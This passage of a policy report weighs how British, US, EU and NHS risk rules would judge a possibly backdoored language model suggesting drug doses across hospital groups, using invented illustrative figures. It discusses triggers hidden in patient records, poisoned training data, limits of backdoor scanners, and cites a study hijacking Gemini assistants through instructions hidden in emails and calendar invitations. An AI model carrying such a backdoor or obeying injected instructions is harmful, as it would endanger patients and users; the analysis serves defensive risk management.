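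The example is good evidence for keeping capable open-weight models available. It is weaker evidence for keeping Chinese ones in particular, since an American open-weight model might have done the job, or the American companies could have given verified investigators a version with fewer guardrails. But CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, so a ban on Chinese models would have meant using something worse. The DHS order wouldn't have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, because it covers only DeepSeek and only federal work. An agency that wanted to use a DeepSeek model in the same way would need a written exception, which is little use during an attack.

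More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers that month not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both sides have money at stake. Published weights do help with detecting backdoors, because Microsoft's scanner requires them. They also let CAISI download GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and test it on its own cloud servers instead of through Z.ai's service.

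Excluding a supplier also removes only part of the risk. American developers train on much the same public web pages as Chinese ones, and somebody could poison those pages without any developer's help. Suppose, as another invented number, that half of the worked case's chance of a backdoor comes from the developer's nationality, so switching developers would halve it. The switch would then prevent 0.0025 expected deaths a year in the hospital group, where the current model saves two lives a year. If the replacement were even 0.2% less effective at saving patients, the switch would cause more deaths than it prevented. At the high illustrative estimate of 1 in 500 a year, the switch would break even if the replacement were 2.5% less effective.

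## Where should the limit of acceptable risk be set?

The threshold approach fixes a limit on risk in advance. This protects people who might be sacrificed for a better total if decisions were based on expected value, and it doesn't require proof of safety, as the strong precautionary principle does. Britain has used such limits for chemical plants and nuclear power stations for decades. In the worked case, which uses invented numbers, the risk from a model used by one hospital group is within the British limit for large accidents, but the risk is fifty times the limit when 100 groups share the same model.

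### Three bands of risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. HSE rules out an activity with an unacceptable risk, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that HSE wouldn't usually ask for further action. People tolerate the risks in between for the sake of some benefit, on condition that the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The bands go back to a 1992 document on nuclear power, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. In June 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework to its website and did not intend to change the principles.

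| Band | One person's risk of death per year |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| Tolerable if ALARP | From those limits down to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million |

HSE describes these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), about 1 worker in 13,000 was killed at work in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

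The average patient in the worked case is in the lowest band by a wide margin. The illustrative event probability is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the backdoor would kill 50 of 500,000 patients:

```
1/10,000 × 50/500,000 = 1 in 100 million a year
```

But analysts often assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed. In the earlier illustration, only the 5,000 patients who take one drug are exposed to the trigger. Their risk is 1/10,000 × 50/5,000, or 1 in a million a year, which is exactly the top of the broadly acceptable band. If the high estimate of 1 in 500 a year replaces 1/10,000, their risk would be 1 in 50,000 a year, well inside the middle band. So the hospital group can't rely on the average alone, even though no patient's risk reaches the unacceptable band on these numbers.

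In the middle band, the hospital has to show that its risk is ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 case, Edwards v. The National Coal Board, in which, as HSE explains, the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An employer can refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk:

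```
take the precaution unless   cost > k × value of the risk it removes
```

An expected-value calculation sets k at 1. The gross-disproportion test requires a larger k, but the courts have given little guidance on how much larger. If k is 10, which is another invented number, a group would have to pay up to £104,000 for the monitoring in the worked case, because its protection against the backdoor is worth about £10,400 a year to that group. The £100,000 audit is worth only £2,264 to one group, so a single group could still refuse it. A national body would have to buy the audit for 100 groups, since it is worth £226,400 to those groups even before multiplying by ten.

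This calculation still depends on a doubtful estimate of the event's probability. In practice, HSE starts by expecting established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. According to its *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, HSE gives extra weight to sound engineering and operational practice where an accident could do great harm. A hospital can likewise check signatures, limit the model's permissions and compare doses with a drug database without first estimating how many attackers there are. But good practice takes time to develop, and nobody has had long to develop it for backdoors.

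### Accidents that kill many people

A hazard that poses little risk to each person can still kill many people at once. Regulators use F-N curves for such hazards, which plot the frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people against N. An F-N criterion is a limit drawn on the same graph.

HSE sets one point on that limit by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The hospital group's illustrative figure is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an event that kills 50 people, so its model's risk is half the limit.

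To judge the national version, the limit has to be extended to 5,000 deaths. The usual way is to draw a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales:

```
F_limit(N) = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^a
```

The exponent a sets how steeply the line falls. With a slope of −1 (a = 1), an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2 (a = 2), which Dutch regulators have used, it must be a hundred times rarer. Both slopes in the table start from the British point.

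| Illustrative values only, apart from the limit for 50 deaths | One hospital group | 100 groups, one shared model | 100 groups, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event probability per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Deaths per event | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Limit with slope −1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Result with slope −1 | Half the limit | 50 times the limit | 50 times the limit |
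| Limit with slope −2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Result with slope −2 | Half the limit | 5,000 times the limit | 50 times the limit |

With a slope of −1, the limit is a cap of 0.01 expected deaths a year (50 deaths × 1/5,000). The shared model causes 0.5, and so do the 100 separate models when judged together as one national system, so both arrangements exceed the limit fiftyfold. The shared model's breach is therefore not an argument against common-mode failure. The verdict changed because the limit was applied to the whole country instead of one hospital group. Sharing is worse than using separate models only under the steeper slope, by a further factor of 100, because that slope treats one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total toll.

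HSE applies its criterion to a "single major industrial activity", meaning one for which analysts assess the risk as a whole. Its examples include all of a company's chemical units within one site boundary, and a pipeline that crosses the country. A hospital group with its own model is like the chemical site. A model shared by 100 groups is more like the pipeline, since one defect can harm people in many places. On this reading, the shared model fails the criterion, even though each separate model would meet it.

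This is probably the best reading for a common-mode failure, but under it the criterion doesn't cap the national total. If 100 chemical sites were each exactly at the limit, the country could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every 50 years. A health minister who cares about the total needs a separate limit for it. A supplier could also try to evade the criterion by selling the same weights to 100 hospital groups under 100 names, so regulators would have to count copies of the weights rather than contracts.

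The choice of unit matters in aviation too. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of less than one failure per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. For one aircraft flying continuously, that would be one failure in about 114,000 years. The hospital group's model also runs all year, and its illustrative event probability is about eleven times higher. But if 10,000 aircraft were in the air at all times (another invented number), the same limit would allow one such failure about every eleven years.

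The F-N limit also ignores benefits. The shared model in the worked case prevents 200 deaths a year and causes an average of 0.5, yet it falls in the band that HSE would normally rule out whatever the benefits. Ignoring benefits is easier to defend for a chemical works beside a housing estate, where the neighbours take the risk and others get most of the profit. Patients who take the risk of a backdoor also benefit from the model. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports crowd.

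Exceeding the limit is a better reason to change how hospitals use the model than to ban it. If monitoring exposed the backdoor after a month, about four patients would die in each group instead of 50, and the national risk would fall from 50 times the limit to about four times. With a slope of −1, an event with the illustrative probability of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable if it kills no more than 100 people. Monitoring would therefore raise the number of groups that could share the model within the limit from two to about 25.

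### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Regulators made these limits for accident frequencies, but the backdoor's event probability of 1 in 10,000 is an average of two cases, weighted by how likely somebody thinks each one is. If the hospital's model has no backdoor, the chance of a trigger is zero. If it has one, the illustrative chance is 1 in 10 a year, which is 500 times the limit for 50 deaths.

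People have to decide before they know which case is real, so it is reasonable to apply a limit to a degree of belief. But the estimate can cross the limit without any change in the model. Allowing for a 1% chance that the assessment had missed an attacker raised the illustrative event probability to about 6 in 10,000, three times the limit for 50 deaths. A clean scan could lower the estimate again, and so could a more optimistic analyst, hired by a hospital that wanted to pass. HSE similarly notes that frequent inspections of machinery can reduce uncertainty about whether a component will fail, but don't make failure less likely unless somebody acts on them.

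Whether the model is acceptable depends heavily on which end of the estimated range has to meet the limit. At the high illustrative estimate of 1 in 500 a year, a single hospital group exceeds the limit tenfold. At the low estimate of 1 in 400,000, the hospital group passes easily, and even the shared national model is only 25% over the limit for 5,000 deaths. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, which is sensible, but a margin wide enough to cover this whole range would rule out the model in every version of the worked case.

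Experience can't settle the matter either. To show with 95% confidence that an event is rarer than 1 in 5,000 a year, a hospital group would need about 15,000 years without one:

```
(1 − 1/5,000)^n = 0.05,   so   n ≈ 15,000
```

With 100 independent models, the country could collect that evidence in 150 years. If all 100 groups shared one model, it would still take 15,000 years, because they would be observing the same weights.

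When a likelihood is very uncertain, HSE's procedure is to assume that the event will happen and concentrate on the consequences. This fits backdoors better than the F-N limit does. The hospital would ask how many patients a backdoor could kill before staff noticed, instead of arguing over whether the probability is 1 in 400,000 or 1 in 500. The number of deaths could still be uncertain, but much of it would depend on things the hospital controls, such as sign-off rules and monitoring.

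### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organisations avoid numerical limits and use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Each hazard gets a score or colour from its position in the grid. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts entries such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

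Cox, who criticised the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, made a similar case against matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Very different risks can land in the same cell, and Cox held that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Matrices can also give a smaller risk the higher score, which misdirects spending. Because the categories are partly subjective, two people can score the same hazard differently.

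A simple matrix produces this kind of error in the worked case. Suppose a risk's likelihood score is 1 if its annual probability is below 1 in 1,000, 2 if it is from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and 3 if it is higher. Its severity score is 1 for fewer than 10 deaths, 2 for 10 to 99, and 3 for 100 or more. The matrix multiplies the two scores.

| Illustrative values only | Faulty batch of infusion pumps | Backdoor, one group | Backdoor, 100 groups sharing a model |
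|---|---|---|---|
| Probability per year | 1 in 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths | 10 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Likelihood × severity | 2 × 2 | 1 × 2 | 1 × 3 |
| **Matrix score** | **4** | **2** | **3** |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The faulty pumps get the highest score, although the shared backdoor causes about 45 times as many expected deaths. Adding more categories would reduce this error but not remove it, because a hazard just above a boundary would still get the same score as one near the top of the same category. The shared backdoor's score would also double to 6 if we used the high estimate of 1 in 500 a year.

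Risk matrices are particularly ill-suited to backdoors. Cox found that matrices can be worse than random guessing when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that rarer hazards tend to be more severe. A hospital's risks largely follow this pattern, ranging from frequent small errors to improbable disasters.

Ratings such as "high" and "critical" help to show which problems need urgent attention, but they can't be compared with a limit such as 1 in 5,000 a year. In the 2025 paper *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair hijacked assistants built on Google's Gemini by hiding instructions in things like emails and calendar invitations. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, and judged that countermeasures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They had evidence of feasibility because they had carried out attacks, but nobody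 can tell from their ratings whether a critical threat to someone's calendar is worse than a medium threat to a hospital's prescriptions. For a backdoor, the likelihood rating would also be mostly guesswork.

A matrix takes few resources and is easy to explain, and filling one in at least makes staff list their hazards. It is good enough for a first sorting, but not for deciding whether 100 hospital groups should run the same model.

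### Thresholds for advanced AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly define their risk limits by what a model can do. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues report that some companies treat reaching a threshold as a reason not to release the model or to stop developing it, while others use it to trigger particular security measures.

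Capability thresholds are an imperfect stand-in for risk, because the harm from a capable model also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well their targets are defended. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves. It also criticizes phrases like "meaningful uplift" as too vague to enforce consistently.

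A model's capability is almost no guide to the risk from backdoors. A well-made backdoor leaves a model's ordinary performance unchanged, so a backdoored model and a clean one would fall on the same side of any capability threshold. A fairly weak model could also kill patients if a hospital let it set doses. The risk depends more on who could have tampered with the model, what the hospital lets it do and how many other hospitals run it.

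Campos and colleagues propose that developers instead start with the harm by setting a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer could set a maximum probability for a described scenario, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for a sign of rising risk and the other for the safeguards required once the risk reaches that level.

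This could work for the hospital case even though nobody can directly measure the probability of a backdoor. The sign of rising risk could be the number of hospital groups that share a model, and the safeguard could be how quickly monitoring detects a pattern of wrong doses. On the illustrative numbers, two groups could share the model without monitoring, but a third could join only if monitoring would expose a backdoor sooner. Officials can count hospitals and test monitoring with planted errors. The calculation that links those measurements to the tolerance is weaker, because it still relies on the illustrative figure of 1 in 10,000.

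Jackson and colleagues give several reasons to distrust such calculations, mainly for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Risk models cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include, so many may give lower bounds, whereas a safety limit needs an upper bound. Most also treat their inputs as independent, but an estimate with five inputs, like the earlier five-link estimate for backdoors, has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Analysts also can't check a forecast against outcomes when the catastrophe has never happened. The workshop's participants suggested using several imperfect models and seeing where their results agree. Two models might give different estimates of the number of deaths but both show that monitoring prevents more of them than an audit, which may be all a hospital needs to know.

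Another approach is to limit marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. This is reasonable when the baseline is what would happen without the new model. But Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use many baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. These baselines can rise. If a hospital accepted each new model because it was only 10% riskier than the last (an invented figure), the risk would nearly double after seven replacements and exceed ten times the original after 25. Because no single increase would look alarming, a limit on marginal risk needs an absolute limit as well.

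It is also unclear how to combine several risks into one verdict. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk can be acceptable if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. The shared national model would easily pass, since on the illustrative numbers it prevents 200 deaths for every 0.5 it causes, but it is intolerable under the F-N criterion. Offsetting is much harder to justify when some people gain and others lose, as would happen if an attacker's trigger targeted one ethnic group.

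### Who should set the limit?

The limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people is what British ministers were prepared to accept at Canvey Island, after a debate in Parliament. No calculation can show that it is the right limit. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, written for the process industries, similarly says that elected representatives define the public's attitude to major hazards in the UK, with advice from experts and consultation with those who may benefit or be harmed. Parliament then gives the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) the power to regulate.

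In AI, developers have mostly set the limit themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they recommend, so companies were setting one implicitly through the safeguards they chose. They argue that regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, and that until regulators do, developers should publish their own and consult the public. A developer knows its model best, but it also earns more if the limit is loose. The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw a similar conflict of interest in auditing, and said that an organisation that provides services to a developer shouldn't later audit it.

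Hospitals have a better claim than developers to set the limit, because they know their patients and can see the benefits. The law already requires organisations to identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI, according to the minutes of a January 2026 HSE board meeting (HSE, 2026). But a hospital group can judge only its own use of a model. In the worked case, each of the 100 groups could correctly report that its illustrative risk was half the limit, while the country's total risk from the shared model was fifty times the limit.

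Only a national body can set a limit for the shared model. It would do better to set one before an attack, because public alarm in the week after would probably make the limit far too strict. The body would also need a register of the underlying models each hospital runs, including those that suppliers have renamed or fine-tuned. Without it, nobody could tell whether the country's hospitals shared one model or ran 100 separate ones.

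## What do the rules for medical software and high-risk AI require?

None of the main rules for medical software sets a numerical limit like the one from Canvey Island. When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, the rules base the assessment on how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness or how severe the harm would be. For a backdoor, this usually leads to more controls rather than a ban. But each rule covers only software with certain uses, and a hospital that downloads a general model to draft letters could fall outside nearly all of them.

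### Exploitability instead of probability

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before companies can sell them. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains what manufacturers should show about security. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a Level 2 guidance, a category for minor changes and clarifications. Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) reports that the new edition refers to the agency's new quality rules instead of the old ones.

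The agency holds that neither historical data nor modelling can show how likely a cybersecurity incident is. Manufacturers should therefore assess exploitability, which is how easily someone could use a vulnerability in the device or the system around it. Exploitability is easier to study because much of the evidence is in the product. An engineer can check whether an outsider's text reaches the model, or whether an attacker would need a password, without knowing how many attackers there are.

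The FDA wants manufacturers to treat every known vulnerability they have not fully fixed as a reasonably foreseeable risk, even if nobody has attacked the device yet. If a hired tester manages to exploit a weakness, manufacturers should expect real attackers to find it easier to exploit as the device ages. They should completely remove any vulnerability listed in the US government's catalogue of those already being exploited. By the same reasoning, cheap demonstrations of backdoors in open-weight models should lead a manufacturer to expect a greater threat from attackers in the future than in the past.

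The agency also recommends assessing safety and security separately, because a control that helps with one can harm the other. In the worked case, whose numbers are all invented, a security team might want to switch off the model at the first suspicious scan, but a safety team would point out that two more patients would die each year without it.

Two of the recommendations apply fairly directly to backdoors. Manufacturers should include supply-chain risks in their threat models and assess all third-party software, including open-source components. They should also supply a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the software components in a device. US law requires this list for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. If a popular model turned out to have a backdoor, hospitals could use these lists to see which of their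 devices contained that model, provided manufacturers had listed the model's weights as well as the program that runs them.

A list of components doesn't show whether one of them has a backdoor, though. The February guidance mostly covers vulnerabilities that can be identified. A draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat, but it remains hard to detect.

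### Assuming the worst

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, includes probability in its definition of risk, which is close to the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51. It doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The manufacturer's management must set a policy on that, including criteria for risks whose probability nobody can estimate. For those risks, the manufacturer must list the possible consequences and base its decisions on them.

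The companion report, ISO/TR 24971, gives sabotage and tampering as examples of events whose probability is very hard to estimate. A planted backdoor is therefore this kind of hazard, even if the report wasn't written with language models in mind.

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) describes two conventional approaches when data on probability are missing. A manufacturer can use a "reasonable worst-case estimate" or set the probability to one. The agency accepts both but suggests scoring the vulnerability instead.

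The event probability in the worked case is the product of two chances, so a manufacturer told to set the probability to one could set either chance, or both, to one. The table compares the results with the two lives a year that the model saves. As before, monitoring means that staff discover the backdoor after a month, when about four patients have died.

| Illustrative values only | Event probability per year | Expected deaths per year, no monitoring | Expected deaths per year, with monitoring |
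|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate | 1 in 500 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Backdoor certainly present, trigger uncertain | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Backdoor certainly present and triggered every year | 1 | 50 | 4 |

With or without monitoring, the model is worth using in the first row and causes more deaths than it prevents in the last. The middle row is the most useful to a hospital because the decision there depends on monitoring. The hospital is in effect deciding whether it would accept the model if it knew that the model had a backdoor.

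The guidance accompanying ISO 14971 divides the probability of harm into two parts, which helps to show what the worst-case assumption leaves open:

```
P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 = chance that a hazardous situation arises
P2 = chance that the hazardous situation leads to harm
```

For the backdoor, the hazardous situation might be a harmful dose in a draft summary. Nobody can measure how often an attacker would cause one, so the manufacturer sets P1 to 1. It can still estimate P2. In the earlier illustration, a quarter of harmful doses reach the patient and 1 in 20 of those patients dies, so P2 is 1 in 80. If clinicians caught all but 1 in 40 of the harmful doses, P2 would be 1 in 800.

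A hospital can test the first part of that calculation by planting wrong doses in practice records and counting how many the clinicians catch. Software engineers are also familiar with setting P1 to one. IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, has long based the strictness of development controls on the assumption that the software will fail.

### Scoring a backdoor that nobody has found

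For devices already on the market, the FDA's 2016 guidance suggests placing each vulnerability in a matrix by its exploitability and the severity of harm to patients, which runs from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). The manufacturer then decides whether the risk is controlled (acceptably low) or uncontrolled. The agency admits that some cases will be unclear but still recommends choosing one or the other.

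In one of its examples, malware infects a machine that analyses gases in the blood. The manufacturer finds that the malware can't alter the machine's data, so it counts the risk to patients as controlled. A backdoor that changed doses would be at the most severe end of the suggested scale. But the scale doesn't distinguish one death from 5,000, so the number of hospitals sharing a model wouldn't affect the result.

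For exploitability, the agency suggests a tool such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, version 3.0, which gives a score out of 10. Suppose an outsider can deliver the trigger in a referral letter, needs no login, and relies on a clinician to sign the result. The payload corrupts the summaries but doesn't steal data or stop the system. On those assumptions, which are again only illustrative, the published formula gives:

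```
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84
impact         = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60
base score     = 6.43, rounded up to 6.5
```

That is a medium score. If no clinician had to sign the summary, it would rise to 7.5, which counts as high.

These figures assume that the backdoor exists. The system multiplies the score by 0.92 when confidence in the report is "unknown", and by 0.91 when no working attack is available. Together these adjustments lower the score only to 5.5. "Unknown" also applies only when somebody has seen signs of a vulnerability. The system has no setting for an unreported flaw that can't be ruled out, so an assessor has to give a suspected backdoor nearly the same score as a confirmed one or leave it unscored.

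A better option is to score weaknesses that the assessor can see. FDA's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures or internal controls. A hospital has such a weakness if it can't trace where its model came from, or if the model can recommend any dose without a second check. Either weakness would be worth fixing even if the model had no backdoor.

The agency's deadlines would be harder to meet for a backdoor than for an ordinary software flaw. Manufacturers normally have to report an uncontrolled risk to the agency. The agency doesn't intend to enforce this if nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm, and the manufacturer warns customers within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60, and belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats. Manufacturers can usually patch an ordinary flaw, but further training doesn't reliably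 remove a backdoor, so they might have to replace the model and test the new one within those 60 days. In some circumstances, the guidance allows a compensating control, such as an outside safeguard, as a long-term solution. A fixed limit on the doses the model can suggest might qualify.

### European device law

The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as reducing them as much as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Unlike the British test of gross disproportion, this definition contains no exception for cost.

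Taken literally, this could require the audit from the worked case, which costs an illustrative £100,000 and is worth only £2,264 a year to one hospital group. But the regulation refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a manufacturer could argue that no audit for backdoors has reached that standard. The duty falls on the manufacturer, which can spread the cost over all its customers, so a strict rule is more reasonable for a company selling to 100 hospital groups than for a single group.

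The regulation sets an order for reducing risks. The manufacturer should first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings to users. A company that relied on clinicians to catch dose errors, when it could have built in a dose limit, would not be following this order.

The regulation's requirements for software include information security and protection against unauthorised access. The EU's cybersecurity guidance for devices, MDCG 2019-16, links security to the rest of the safety assessment and asks manufacturers to consider how someone might exploit a vulnerability through foreseeable misuse. These provisions do not neatly cover a backdoor, because the attacker may never gain unauthorised access to the device. The manufacturer installs the backdoor along with the model, and an ordinary patient record may contain the trigger.

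### The NHS hazard matrix

England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their products. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use. A trained clinical safety officer oversees the work.

The NHS's *Core Information Standard* includes the matrix that these assessments commonly use:

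| Consequence | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A single death is classed as a major consequence, and more than one as catastrophic. Risk ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, so the organisation must eliminate or control the hazard. A rating of 3 is undesirable and becomes acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A rating of 2 is acceptable when the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit, and a rating of 1 requires no action.

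A backdoor that could kill 50 patients therefore gets at least a 3, however unlikely it is. The lowest probability category, very low, covers a possibility that is "negligible or nearly negligible". This is a threshold approach with a precautionary element, because a low enough probability can make the risk of a single death tolerable, but not the risk of several.

Whether the hospital group can use the model then depends on what counts as "impractical". At a rating of 2, the group could refuse the £100,000 audit by showing that it costs more than it is worth. At 3, it would have to show that the audit was impractical, which is harder. It would also have to explain why it couldn't remove the dose suggestions and use the model only for the rest of the summary. Safehand's *ALARP in Digital Health* (2018) notes that ALARP is in the guidance on implementing the standards but not in the standards'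 own specifications, so organisations have some freedom in deciding when to stop reducing a risk.

In practice, a risk rating of 3 doesn't always lead to long arguments. The *Clinical Safety Case Report* for an NHS standard on personalised care plans identified 17 hazards, three of which were still rated 3 after the extra controls.

The rating changes little when a hospital reduces the harm from a backdoor. If monitoring cut the illustrative death toll from 50 to four, the rating would still be 3, because four deaths are still catastrophic. It would also be 3 for 5,000 deaths across the country. But a small change in how the probability is described could reverse the decision. The high estimate of 1 in 500 a year might count as "low" instead of "very low", since "low" covers things that could occur but mostly won't. The rating would then be 4, and the hospital couldn't accept the risk without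 more controls.

The categories also don't specify a period or a number of patients, so the hospital needs to choose both before it can use the matrix. In the worked case, the model's ordinary errors cause an illustrative three deaths a year among 500,000 patients. A fatal error would be rated 5 for the whole group, because at least one is almost certain this year, but 2 for any one patient, because it is very unlikely to happen to them.

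### How a backdoor can drop out of the hazard log

A hospital might never rate the risk of a backdoor. TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) shows how one NHS trust, Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, applies DCB0160. It lists kinds of functionality that staff may consider leaving out of the assessment, including any that would be harmful only "if it was used maliciously". Dose suggestions wouldn't qualify, since an innocent mistake could also make them harmful. But staff who applied the same reasoning to the causes of wrong doses might record accidental errors and leave out deliberate tampering.

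The trust also rates severity and likelihood by what would typically happen in the real world, because almost any fault in health software could kill somebody in extraordinary circumstances. This is sensible for most hazards, but a backdoor typically does nothing, so the rating would leave out the extraordinary circumstances that make it a concern.

Other parts of the procedure would bring backdoors back into consideration. TEWV includes third-party components in the assessment if they could contribute to harm, and warns that their original suppliers are unlikely to have assessed them for use in health care. That description fits a general-purpose language model well. The trust also lists a technical security assessment among the documents that support a safety case. The danger is that clinicians will leave attacks to security staff, who will expect the clinicians to assess the harm to patients.

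If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable measure has been taken, the trust's senior managers can weigh it against the clinical benefits. The two lives saved each year would count only at this stage. Under the procedure, such comparisons are expected only in exceptional circumstances. This makes expected value a last resort, whereas HM Treasury's guidance makes it the normal way to compare options.

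### Standards older than the technology

The current versions of both NHS standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately cover AI or ambient voice technology, which includes software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Manufacturers, clinicians and other experts in 11 focus groups also identified AI governance as a gap and thought the existing ways of enforcing the standards were too weak. NHS England set its consultation on changes to close on 11 September 2026. In July, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the page for DCB0160, still listed the 2018 version as active.

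NHS England had already issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025, which expects organisations to apply both safety standards. Under this guidance, software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably is. This is a useful precedent for discharge summaries, although it was written for products that suppliers sell, not for a model that a hospital downloads and adapts itself.

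Official sources differ on how binding the standards are. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, last reviewed in January 2023, calls compliance "legally required". NHS England describes a weaker duty to "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, so health bodies could have to comply with future versions of the standards, and the law can now apply to IT providers too. The revision of the standards is therefore a good opportunity to require every safety case to consider deliberate sabotage as a hazard.

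### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these rules that expressly requires protection against poisoned models. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk AI systems must have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). A company that built a dose-suggestion product on a downloaded model would have to consider whether somebody had tampered with that model.

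It is less clear what would satisfy the duty. A company that starts from published weights can't stop others from poisoning data that somebody else collected years ago. It can run Microsoft's scanner, but the scanner may miss a payload that changes doses. Its strongest measures would probably be those that limit the damage, such as dose checks and a way to switch the model off quickly.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Like ISO 14971, the Act sets no number for acceptable risk. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. A threshold for ordinary errors might be no more than one wrong dose in 10,000 test summaries (an invented figure). A backdoored model would pass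 that test if none of the summaries contained the trigger.

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that European law requires an outside body to assess. Most software that informs treatment decisions needs such an assessment. The Act also lists certain uses as high-risk whatever the product, including triage of emergency patients and public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The list would cover an AI system that did the work of Australia's Robodebt scheme, but Robodebt itself probably wouldn't count as AI, because people wrote its averaging rule.

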